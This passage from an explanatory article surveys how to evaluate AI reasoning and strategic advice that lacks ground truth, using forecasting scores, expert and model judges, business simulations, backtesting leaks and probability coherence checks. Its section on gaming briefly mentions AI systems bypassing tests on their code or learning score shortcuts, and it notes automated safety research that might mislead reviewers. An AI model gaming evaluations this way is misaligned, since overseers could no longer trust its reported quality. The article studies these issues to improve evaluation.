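# Evaluating AI reasoning and strategic advice on questions without ground truth

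## Why some advice cannot be scored against outcomes

People ask AI systems for strategy memos, long-range forecasts, philosophical arguments, research proposals and summaries of evidence. For many other tasks, an evaluator can easily judge how good a response is and how far to rely on it, because they have the right answer or can run a test that produces it. Researchers call this answer *ground truth*. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, attributes part of the success of AI coding agents to ground truth, since it is easy to find out whether a program works. Nobody can run a comparable test on a forecast for 2060 or on the claim that one moral theory is better than another.

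The *adviser* is the AI system under evaluation, and the *judge* is the person or model that scores its work. Without ground truth, the judge has to assess the adviser's work by some other method, and the quality of that method is a separate problem.

### Three kinds of question

Some questions resolve soon. Whether a central bank will raise interest rates at its next meeting has an answer within weeks, and an evaluator who collects many such forecasts can score them. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened:

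Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, at 0.117 and Grok 4.20, tested a year later, at 0.102, on a version of the score adjusted for question difficulty. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The human forecasts in that comparison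 date from 2024, so the comparison rests partly on extrapolation.

Other questions have an answer that arrives too late to help. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored geopolitical forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 over periods of 5, 10 and 25 years, the longest ending in 2022. The results help show which forecasters to trust in general (specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation, for instance), but they came too late for a minister setting policy in 1997. Some forecasts cannot be scored even after the wait. The funder Open Philanthropy points out that many historical long-range forecasts are too imprecise to score, and that even a precise one can become uncheckable, for example if a government agency no longer measures the variable reliably.

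So far, there is only weak evidence that scoring forecasters on questions that resolve soon can identify whom to trust on distant ones. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered predictions from 169 superforecasters and domain experts on 172 questions, ranging from events in the next few years to threats to humanity by 2100. When 38 of the questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared participants' short-run accuracy with their long-run views. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. More accurate forecasters did not lean towards any particular long-run view, so their accuracy could not settle whose view of 2100 to believe. Skill on short-run questions might still carry over to long-run ones, but this tournament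 cannot yet show it.

Some questions never resolve because we can't observe the alternatives to a decision. A government that adopts one policy never observes the same years under another, so historians could know everything about the policy it chose and still not know whether it was the best option. Many questions in philosophy, and many judgements implicit in practical advice, also stay open because no observation would settle them.

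### Conceptual questions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) introduces a collection of critiques with expert ratings. It defines a *conceptual question* as one that has no realistically accessible ground truth answer and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but on which people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. An example is whether humans have free will.

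The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is one of their examples of a question that is not conceptual, though it is extremely hard. It stood open from 1859, and many mathematicians doubted they would live to see a proof, but they always agreed on what would count as one. A proof found with AI appeared in November 2026, and the community around the proof-checking language Lean confirmed it, as Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reported.

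The second half of the definition excludes questions that argument cannot help answer, such as how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head. No one can find out the answer, and an adviser's opinion on it would be worthless. When the question is about free will or what counts as a fair distribution of risk, a reader can at least tell a serious objection from a confused one.

Real problems often mix the two kinds of question. Cooper and colleagues give the example of combining many people's preferences into one social choice. Whether a set of voting axioms is mutually inconsistent is a mathematical question, but answering it doesn't settle the conceptual question of whether a formal definition faithfully captures the intuitive idea it is supposed to represent.

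### Carlsmith's three domains

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how it can be evaluated. He writes about research into making AI systems behave as intended, but the division applies more widely.

Researchers in what he calls "number go up" domains have a clear quantitative metric to improve. His standard example is a language model's error in predicting internet text. Anyone can see from the metric whether a change helped, and developers can train models directly on it.

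In ordinary empirical science, which Carlsmith calls "normal science", no single number measures success. Biologists ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret its result, and what to try next. Carlsmith still thinks humans have a fairly strong record of evaluating such work, because experiments repeatedly test ideas against data and formal methods such as mathematical proof let people check reasoning step by step. Work is harder to judge in fields with less of either, such as neuroscience, where researchers have limited access to the living brain, and economics, where they often cannot run controlled experiments.

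Conceptual research can't be checked by testing predictions or verifying mathematics. Evaluators have to judge it by thinking and arguing about it, with no answer available to confirm or correct their view. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and certain kinds of political debate. He includes futurism because evaluators have to judge it before the answers are known. His category therefore covers questions that resolve too late as well as those that never resolve, which makes it somewhat wider than Cooper and colleagues' definition. The category does not depend on how abstract the work is. Carlsmith excludes Einstein's theory of relativity, although it was a great conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

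As evidence that evaluation is weaker in conceptual research, he points to disagreement, which is widespread there and persists far more than in the empirical sciences. He acknowledges that philosophers agree more about which work is good than about which conclusions are true, which gives a judge some basis for evaluation. But he thinks even the remaining disagreement about quality is a reason for pessimism.

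AI authorship adds a further difficulty. Someone reading a colleague's paper usually has some evidence about how it was produced, such as reason to think the colleague was honestly trying to do good research. Carlsmith argues that this evidence may be harder to get for AI systems, so evaluators must rely more on judging the text itself, which is where they are weakest in conceptual work.

### Why one outcome reveals little about one decision

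Judging advice by its result works badly for a single decision, even when the result is quick and unambiguous.

Suppose an adviser recommends that a firm put £1 million into a project with a 70% chance of paying back £3 million and a 30% chance of paying back nothing. The expected payback is £2.1 million, for an expected profit of £1.1 million, so a firm that can absorb the loss should invest, even though it will lose the full £1 million three times in ten. A second adviser recommends a different £1 million project, with only a 30% chance of paying back £2 million. This is bad advice because the expected loss is £400,000, but the project will still succeed three times in ten.

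If the two projects are independent and an evaluator records only success or failure, the good advice will fail while the bad advice succeeds 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Both will succeed or both will fail 42% of the time, and the evaluator then can't tell which advice was better. The better adviser will come out ahead only 49% of the time.

Scoring probabilities instead of decisions does not remove the problem. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 90%. Seven times in ten the event happens, and the overconfident forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.09. The accurate forecaster does better only on average, scoring 0.21 against 0.25 over a long run of similar questions. Telling good advisers from lucky ones also takes many decisions. By the usual statistical conventions (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance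 of detecting a real difference), it takes about 150 independent decisions to distinguish an adviser who is right 60% of the time from a coin toss, and few organisations make that many comparable strategic decisions.

Forecasting tournament scores are noisy even with many questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, but scores varied so much between questions that two equally good teams would show a gap at least that big about 93% of the time.

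A striking miss needs the same caution. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given a 2.3% probability. Events with a true probability of 2.3% happen about once in 43 tries. The pattern across four AI benchmarks is stronger evidence that these forecasters misjudged AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that they gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while domain experts gave 24.6%. Because all four outcomes depended on the same underlying trend, they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be.

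### Measuring quality without an answer sheet

When there are no outcomes to score advice against, evaluators have to rely on a judge's verdict. The judge may be an expert, a panel or a *model judge*, meaning an AI model that scores another system's work. Model judges are cheap and quick but can be badly wrong. In one case from Cooper and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 gave 0.9 out of 1 to a critique that three specialists had rated 0, 0 and 0.05.

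*Inter-rater agreement* is how often, or how closely, independent raters give the same verdict on the same item. The raw figure can be misleading because two raters who each approve 90% of memos at random will agree 82% of the time, so it should be compared with the agreement expected by chance.

When a model's score depends on matching raters, disagreement among them also limits how high it can score. The *ceiling* is the best score a perfect model could expect. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) estimates a ceiling of roughly 85 out of 100 on its test of judging arguments, so a model that scored 80 would have only about 5 points left to gain, rather than 20.

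A measure is *reliable* if repeating it, or having another rater apply it, gives the same result. It is *valid* if it tracks the quality the evaluator cares about. A memo's word count is almost perfectly reliable, but it is nearly useless for deciding whether to follow the memo's advice. High agreement between raters is evidence only of reliability. Five economists who trained in the same department may agree about a memo because they all overlook the same flaw.

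*Gaming* means raising a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. An AI system can do this by cheating, such as by bypassing the tests on its code, or without any intention to cheat, if training rewards a shortcut. Cooper and colleagues warn of one such shortcut in their dataset. The long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong, while the model-written ones are disproportionately weak, so a model judge could do well by recognising the style. Forethought worries more broadly that, in conceptual work, people are poor at telling in the moment whether an explanation clarifies or merely satisfies. A developer who trains a model on what they find helpful may therefore make it more persuasive instead of more accurate.

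### Two tests for any method

Every method of judging advice without ground truth should be tested on whether it resists gaming and whether it still gives useful information when the adviser is more capable than the judge.

An evaluation method needs to keep working when models are optimised for its scores, because once a score matters, developers train models on it or use it to choose between models. Models can then exploit any gap between the score and real quality, so a method that works on other advice may fail on advice optimised to score well.

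The second reason is the *capability gap*, the difference in ability between adviser and judge. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked how anyone could evaluate a model with superhuman abilities, given that humans would be "poor proxies for ground truth". Already in chess, when a grandmaster marks a top engine's move as a mistake, the grandmaster has more likely missed something. A judge could make the same error about advice on strategy or philosophy, without the later positions that can show who was right in chess.

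A method for evaluating advice can be hard to game but become less useful when the adviser is more capable than the evaluators, or the reverse. A panel of experts who keep their identities and criteria secret is hard to game, but its verdict becomes less useful once the adviser understands more than the panel does. Checking whether an adviser's probabilities add up requires no expertise in the subject, so it still works when the adviser is more capable than the evaluators. However, a developer could train a model to pass this check without improving its advice.

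Several researchers want evaluations that meet these tests to be ready before people rely on AI advice for high-stakes decisions. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) singles out the decisions of governments and leading AI companies, and notes that good evaluations benefit from a long record of AI answers to important real questions. Building such a record takes time, as does collecting human judgements, which more AI labour may not speed up in proportion. Forethought adds that tools people come to trust early are hard to displace, whether or not they deserve that trust. Another reason to start soon is political, since people may be more willing to fund a new method of inquiry before they learn that it contradicts their views.

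Carlsmith is less worried that these evaluation problems will be neglected in general, because companies that want to automate business strategy or drug discovery have strong commercial reasons to solve many of the same ones. He worries more about timing and stakes. A company whose training run fails because of bad AI advice can try again, but if reviewers are misled by automated safety research about a dangerous system, they may not get another chance.

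## Separating the parts of advice that can be scored

Strategic advice usually mixes claims someone can check today with claims nobody will ever be able to check. An evaluator who gives the whole piece a single mark loses the information the checkable claims could provide. It is better to split the advice first and evaluate each part with the strongest method available.

### A worked example

The following example is invented. A mid-sized government asks an AI adviser whether to build its own AI computing centre, rent capacity from foreign cloud companies, or wait two years before deciding. The adviser's memo, dated December 2026, ranks the options in the order build, rent, wait. Much depends on export limits, the restrictions that other governments place on selling advanced AI chips and computing services abroad. The memo gives three probabilities:

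- Export limits tighten by 2029: 0.40
- Limits tighten and rented capacity becomes unavailable: 0.35
- Limits tighten and rented capacity stays available: 0.15

The last two should add up to the first, and they don't. The memo also makes three arguments for building:

- **Security:** a government that owns its computers can keep using them if foreign suppliers stop serving it.
- **Skills:** running a centre would train engineers whom the country's firms and universities need.
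- **Delay:** chips and grid connections take years to obtain, so a government that waits for the limits to tighten will be too late to build.

Finally, it states that public bodies spent £60 million on rented computing last year, and it gives a 0.70 probability that the main supplier will raise its prices within six months.

### Splitting the memo

The evaluator splits the memo into individual claims, even when one sentence contains several. For example, "Renters will lose access once limits tighten, so the government should build" contains a conditional claim about what happens if limits tighten and a recommendation to build. It also relies on an unstated value judgement that avoiding the loss of access is worth the cost of a computing centre.

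| Part | Example from the memo | How to evaluate it |
|---|---|---|
| Source-checkable fact | Public bodies spent £60 million on rented computing | Compare with the published accounts, using a rubric that lists the facts to check |
| Near-term forecast | 0.70 that the supplier raises prices within six months | Brier score, pooled with many other forecasts |
| Long-term forecast | 0.40 that limits tighten by 2029 | Coherence and stability checks now, comparison with other forecasters, Brier score in 2029 |
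| Conditional claim | If limits tighten, renters lose access | Coherence checks now, Brier score only if limits tighten |
| Argument | A government that waits will be too late to build | Argument ratings or debate |
| Value judgement | Security of supply is worth paying extra for | Ask the government whether it agrees, and check that the adviser's preferences are consistent |
| Recommendation | Build, rent, wait | Expert panel, comparison with other memos, stand-in outcomes |

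Conditional claims are hard to score because their conditions may never be met. The memo estimates a 60% chance that limits will not tighten by 2029, and if they don't, nobody will find out whether renters would have lost access under tighter limits. Likewise, claims about the options the government rejects can never be scored.

Value judgements are easy to miss because they are often part of a calculation. Suppose that building costs £300 million more than renting over ten years, and that losing access to rented capacity would cost the government £800 million. At the memo's probability of 0.35, the expected loss from renting is £280 million, which is £20 million less than the extra cost of building. On these figures, building ranks first only if the government would pay at least £20 million for greater certainty or for the engineers' training. Ministers have to decide whether those benefits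 are worth that much, and forecasting scores can't settle the question.

The evaluator can use the same calculation to decide which figures to check most carefully. Building would pay for itself at any probability above 0.375, so a small error in the estimate of 0.35 could reverse the conclusion about cost. An error of a few million pounds in last year's spending would change almost nothing.

Evaluators who split a memo into parts can score only what it contains, so someone still has to judge the memo as a whole. If the best option was to share a centre with a neighbouring country and the adviser never thought of it, every part could score well and the advice would still be poor.

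### Stand-in outcomes

The recommendation is the part of the advice that matters most to the government and the hardest to score. One approach is to test the adviser on a different task that produces a scorable result, such as success in a simulation. This result is a *stand-in outcome*, used in place of one that cannot be observed.

In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a published debate (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), the strategy scholar Felipe Csaszar argues that AI can learn strategy only if researchers make strategy verifiable. He wants his field to build many more stand-ins, and proposes prediction tasks with real outcomes, expert comparisons of AI and human plans, and tests of abilities such as causal reasoning. Researchers have already tried several versions of the first two, as well as business simulations. A good result on any stand-in is useful to the government only if advisers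 who do well on it also give better advice on the kinds of decisions the government faces.

### A simulated battery company

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 language models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use for teaching. The player runs a fictional battery maker for eight years. At the start, an established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue, and a new technology, the supercapacitor, brings in the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget between the two technologies. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts into sales of the established batteries. Supercapacitors can then become the main source of growth only if the player has already funded them for several years. A player who badly misses sales forecasts, or loses money three years in a row, is fired and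 the game ends.

Teaching materials explain how to win the Back Bay Battery simulation, so Allen and McDonald renamed its company, technologies and customers. To test the renaming, they asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, and four described the simulation in detail. When they asked about "EnergyCo", the new name, no model gave useful advice. This suggests that the new name alone doesn't reveal the simulation, but a model that saw the full briefing might still recognise it from its structure.

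The score is the average of three results: total profit, total revenue, and supercapacitor revenue in the final year. Each is rescaled so the worst run gets 0 and the best gets 1. Early models such as GPT-3.5 did badly. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, did best, and several models from around that time beat the average score of 249 MBA students. Newer models that were stronger on most other tests, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, fell below the student average. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made high profits from the established batteries but neglected supercapacitors. The study's newest models date from December 2025, so later ones may not share this weakness.

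Whether this is a weakness depends partly on the scoring. The standard instructions did not tell the models whether to aim for profit, revenue or growth, and the composite score weights all three equally. Suppose one model scores 0.9 on profit, 0.3 on revenue and 0 on supercapacitors, while another scores 0.6 on each. With equal weights, the second wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If the owners care mostly about profit and weight it at 80%, with 10% for each of the others, the first wins by 0.75 to 0.6. The benchmark therefore contains a value judgement, much as the memo does. Among the newer models, GPT-5 improved slightly when instructed to focus on the new technology but still trailed the best results under the standard instructions, while o3-mini overspent on supercapacitors and did much worse.

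The larger problem is that the simulation's designers decided in advance that early investment in supercapacitors could pay off. In a real market, the new technology might never become good enough. A high score is evidence that a model can balance competing goals over several years with delayed feedback, but it is little evidence that the model can tell which real technologies are worth backing. The government could commission a simulation of its own decision, but the designers would have to program in how likely export limits are to tighten, which is one of the things the government wanted the adviser to tell it.

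### Expert opinion in place of an outcome

Other studies have used expert judgement as the stand-in. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 976 managers recruited online. Each manager wrote a plan for a profitable technology start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years, and estimated its probability of success. The managers then revised their plans. Some worked alone, some could consult GPT-4o through an ordinary chat window, and the rest used a simplified version of a system called "Aristotle". In Aristotle, one AI agent passes each request to either a second agent that proposes business theories or a third that coaches the user. Aristotle also ran on GPT-4o, and both AI groups saw the same interface and name, so comparing these two groups isolates the effect of the multi-agent design.

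Two experts rated every plan from 1 to 5 before and after revision, without knowing which condition it came from. The table shows how much more each AI group's results rose than those of comparable managers working alone. An asterisk marks differences significant at the 5% level.

| Managers | AI system | Own estimate of success (percentage points) | Experts' quality rating (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
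| All 976 | GPT-4o | +1.7 | +0.26* |
| All 976 | Aristotle | +3.3* | −0.03 |
| 113 with PhDs | GPT-4o | +4.7* | +0.55 |
| 113 with PhDs | Aristotle | +8.4* | +0.16 |
| 184 with at least 10 years' managerial experience | GPT-4o | +0.8 | +0.20 |
| 184 with at least 10 years' managerial experience | Aristotle | +4.0 | +0.42* |

Aristotle made managers more optimistic than GPT-4o did, but on average it did not improve their plans. The gap was widest among managers with PhDs. An official's increased confidence in a decision after reading a memo is therefore poor evidence that the memo is good.

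The results for subgroups are less certain, because the groups are small and the researchers tested many outcomes. Camuffo and colleagues conclude that experienced managers improved their plans with Aristotle without becoming overconfident, but these managers' confidence in their plans rose by a statistically significant 0.39 points on a seven-point scale.

Nobody built any of the start-ups, so the experiment measures whether AI help produces plans that two experts prefer. The experts also estimated each plan's probability of success, but before revision these estimates had a correlation of 0.92 with their quality ratings, so the two measures reflected nearly the same judgement. Two AI models also rated the plans, but their exact scores agreed with the experts' only slightly more than chance would predict. Camuffo and colleagues chose a fairly simple problem to make any benefit harder to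 detect, and they acknowledge that it may not represent real strategic problems or their stakes.

Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, tested AI as a judge of strategy rather than as an assistant. They used 60 AI-generated business models and 60 from a competition. Language models judged which of two business models from the same industry was more likely to succeed, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings with those of human experts.

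Individual verdicts were unreliable. *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the study, reports that GPT-4 Turbo at its best picked the same winner 80.9% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the pair. GPT-3.5's consistency fell as low as 29.9%. Coin-toss verdicts would be consistent 50% of the time, so a score that far below 50% means the model often chose by position.

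Pooling many verdicts from different models, prompts and assigned roles (such as founder or investor) worked much better, raising the correlation with the experts to about 0.67 in both sets. Most of the gain came from the number of verdicts, and variety among them added less. The pooled verdicts matched the experts' choice of best business model in 5 of 10 industries in the first set and 4 of 10 in the second. With an average of six candidates per industry, random picks would match in one or two.

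All of these figures measure agreement with experts, who may be wrong. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) object that an AI and an expert can agree because they share biases. They therefore looked for a task where answers could be checked against real outcomes.

### Real outcomes that arrive within weeks

Csaszar and his co-authors chose 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. All had launched after the models' training data ended, and nobody yet knew how much they would raise. The models read anonymous summaries and predicted the winner of every pair, in both orders, so each model made 870 comparisons. The same comparisons were divided among 346 managers, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects.

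The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking that correlated at 0.74 with the money raised, and it ordered 79% of pairs of projects correctly. The managers' combined ranking correlated at 0.19. The three investors' rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the best investor ordered 67% of pairs correctly. With only 30 projects, the difference between the best model and the best investor falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.063).

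This is a serious problem for studies that use agreement with experts as the outcome. A model that perfectly imitated the weakest of these investors would have ranked the projects hardly better than chance, but would have scored highly in a study that used that investor's opinion as the standard.

The tournament also shows how much the choice of stand-in matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did worse than the average MBA student at running the battery company, yet Gemini came first on the Kickstarter task and the GPT-5 family was close behind. A government could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same adviser depending on which test it used. This may be because predicting what backers will fund requires no plan and no trade-off between present and future profits. Raising money also doesn't show that a product will succeed, or that investing in it is wise. The government's decision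 involves both prediction and planning, and neither test measures how well an adviser would combine them.

### Past cases with later information hidden

Evaluators can avoid waiting for new outcomes by asking about old ones. They choose a past date, give the adviser only the information available then, and score its forecasts against what happened. Researchers call this *backtesting* or *pastcasting*. It makes long horizons possible in principle, since an evaluator could ask in 2026 about a decision from 2016, but the model's training data may already include the outcome.

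Leaks can come from the model's training data, from its search results or from the questions themselves. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives examples of search engines returning misdated articles despite a date restriction. In another case, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became central to public debate only later, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Question writers can leak information because they know what turned out to matter. For example, an evaluator who asks about a particular export limit because it later made the news hints to the adviser that the limit is important.

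*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that telling a model to ignore what it learned after the cut-off does not solve this, because models cannot reliably tell which of their knowledge is that recent. It proposes software that checks the date of each claim in the model's reasoning and lets only verified claims count towards the answer.

Even a small leak can distort the score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as a pull towards the true outcome:

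P = (1 − w) × H + w × o

Here H is the honest forecast, o is the outcome (1 or 0), and w is the strength of the leak, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect recall. The leak multiplies the forecast's error by (1 − w), and the Brier score squares that error, so the score falls by a fraction w(2 − w). Suppose the adviser's honest forecast that limits will tighten is 0.40, and they do tighten. Its honest Brier score is 0.36. A leak with w = 0.5 moves the forecast to 0.70 and lowers the score to 0.09. That drop of 0.27 is three quarters of the improvement that perfect recall would give.

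The distortion is greatest for surprising events. With an honest forecast of 0.10, the same half-strength leak would improve the score by about 0.61, compared with 0.27 in the example above. To test the theory, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on documents that differed only in whether they stated how events had turned out. The advantage of the copy that saw the outcomes grew with the number of documents it saw about each question, and was about 13 times larger on the hardest fifth of questions than on the easiest. On the hardest questions, the advantage was still smaller than the formula predicted. Leaks therefore make a test least trustworthy on surprising events, where foresight is most valuable.

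Evaluators often check for leaked answers by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training data end, but Zhang and Stadie show that this check can mislead. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their training data ended, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, which evaluators would usually take as a sign of a leak. Their forecasts got worse on later questions because a model's information about the world goes out of date after its training data end. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in scores at the exact date when training data end, or comparing the model with a similar one that cannot have been trained on the outcomes. Even these methods could miss leaks that improve a Brier score by 0.05.

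That is more than the gap between the best and worst of four leading forecasters in a carefully controlled test. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,417 questions asked in October 2025 and resolved by the end of that year. The agents could search only a frozen collection of about 10,000 web pages per question, and the main comparison included only models whose training data ended before October. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.131, and Grok 4.20 had the worst, 0.165. The researchers excluded a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, because it seemed to be using information from after the questions were asked. Each set of questions therefore has to be replaced as new models arrive.

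An alternative is to train a model only on old text. In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the strategy scholar Teppo Felin describes language models from the University of Zurich whose training data stop at dates between 1913 and 1946. These models cannot have learned about later events, but a government would not use one for advice, and we could infer little about a modern system from its score.

Past cases can also show why an adviser goes wrong. Liptay and colleagues had expert forecasters review 130 of Opus 4.6's weakest forecasts. They chose some for their poor scores and others because a stronger AI forecaster had done much better with the same information, a comparison that helps separate bad reasoning from bad luck. The experts found significant strategic reasoning errors in 24 of the forecasts. In one, Opus 4.6 gave a 72% chance that Nigerian university staff would begin a new national strike,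 relying heavily on a union leader's threat. The stronger forecaster gave 30%, citing progress in negotiations, and no such strike took place. An adviser that takes threats at face value could make the same mistake about export limits. But the review covered only weak forecasts, so it could not find cases where the model was right for bad reasons.

These questions resolved within about eleven weeks, while the memo looks ahead to 2029. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found no clear link between short-run accuracy and long-run views. Older cases would allow a longer horizon, but today's models were trained on accounts of how most of them ended. With past cases, as with new ones, we also can't observe what would have happened if the rejected options had been chosen.

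## Checking whether probabilities and preferences fit together

Nobody can score the memo's forecasts about export limits until 2029, but an evaluator can already show that they cannot all be right. The memo gives a 0.40 probability that limits tighten, then splits that event into two parts whose probabilities add up to 0.50. The forecasts lack *coherence*, the logical fit between answers to related questions.

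In 2023, Fluri and colleagues proposed using such checks on AI systems that may know more than their evaluators. Their approach is a form of metamorphic testing, which programmers use when they can't tell whether a single output is correct but know how two outputs should relate. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't change who should win. But when the researchers rotated or mirrored positions, Leela's estimate of a player's winning chances sometimes changed by as much as 69%. An amateur who can't judge either position can still tell that at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

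### The procedure

A coherence check has five steps:

1. Write a base question with exact conditions for a yes, such as "Will export limits tighten by 2029?"
2. Write further questions whose answers logically constrain the first, such as whether limits will tighten and rented capacity stay available.
3. Confirm that the logical link holds, including the dates and definitions.
4. Put each question to the adviser in a separate session, so that it can't see its other answers.
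5. Compare the answers with the rule that connects them, and measure the size of any violation.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues automated these steps in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 more from news articles, and used GPT-4o to combine them into linked sets. Random combinations can produce absurd questions, such as what SpaceX will be worth given a certain growth in Sri Lanka's rice production, so the researchers had a model score how relevant the questions were to each other and kept the highest-scoring combinations. They used another model call to reject sets with faulty links, such as a supposed negation that did not cover exactly the opposite case.

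Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models linked questions about future events, either in separate chats or in one conversation. In separate chats, the models' answers broke probability rules more than 50% of the time for almost every combination of model and rule. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. The researchers conclude that models can apply elementary probability rules when they see their earlier answers, but do not carry one consistent set of beliefs from chat to chat.

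The right test setting depends on how people will use the adviser. Officials who ask it related questions on different days need to know how consistent its answers are across separate sessions. The memo's error is more surprising because all three figures appear in one document.

### The main rules

In the table below, P(A) is the adviser's probability for event A, and P(B given A) is its probability for B if A happens. The rule names come from Paleka and colleagues. The examples use the memo's probabilities of 0.40 for tighter limits and 0.70 for a price rise by the main supplier.

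| Rule | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | "Limits don't tighten" must get 0.60 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | "Tighten by 2028" can get at most 0.40 |
| And | max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) | Tighter limits and a price rise together must get between 0.10 and 0.40 |
| Or | max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)) | At least one of the two must get between 0.70 and 1 |
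| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | If both together get 0.30, at least one must get 0.80 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | The two ways limits can tighten must add up to 0.40 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | If limits tighten, losing access must get 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | See below |

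Paleka and colleagues also extend the conditional rule to a chain of three events, and they test stability by comparing answers to rewordings of the same question.

The memo breaks the "but" rule because its probabilities that limits tighten and access is lost (0.35) and that limits tighten but access is kept (0.15) add up to 0.50, not the 0.40 it gives for limits tightening. The conditional rule shows the same error. Dividing each probability by 0.40 gives an 87.5% chance of losing access if limits tighten and a 37.5% chance of keeping it, which add up to 125% instead of 100%.

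Under the expected evidence rule, the adviser's current probability should equal the average of its possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Suppose it would put the probability of tighter limits at 0.50 after seeing the supplier raise prices and at 0.30 after seeing no rise. Since it gives a price rise a probability of 0.70, the average is 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.44. Its estimate today should therefore be 0.44, not 0.40.

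### De Finetti's theorem and arbitrage profit

To compare advisers, an evaluator needs one score that covers violations of different rules, and betting provides one. The evaluator treats each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens, and assumes that the adviser must buy or sell any ticket at the price the adviser stated.

A bettor facing the memo can buy a ticket on tighter limits for £0.40 and sell the adviser a ticket on each of the two parts, for £0.35 and £0.15. The bettor makes £0.10 whatever happens:

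| Outcome | Buy "limits tighten" | Sell "tighten, access lost" | Sell "tighten, access kept" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits tighten, access lost | +0.60 | −0.65 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| Limits tighten, access kept | +0.60 | +0.35 | −0.85 | +0.10 |
| Limits don't tighten | −0.40 | +0.35 | +0.15 | +0.10 |

Philosophers and economists call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that the probabilities someone states for a finite set of events are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Stated probabilities are coherent if at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes would produce all of them. Half of the theorem has a short proof. If such a distribution exists, every bet at the stated prices has an average profit of zero under it, so no set of these bets can make money in every outcome.

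Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to measure how incoherent a model is. Their score is the *arbitrage profit*, the largest gain a bettor can guarantee per unit staked. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, with a negative stake for a bet against it, so as to

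maximise t, subject to

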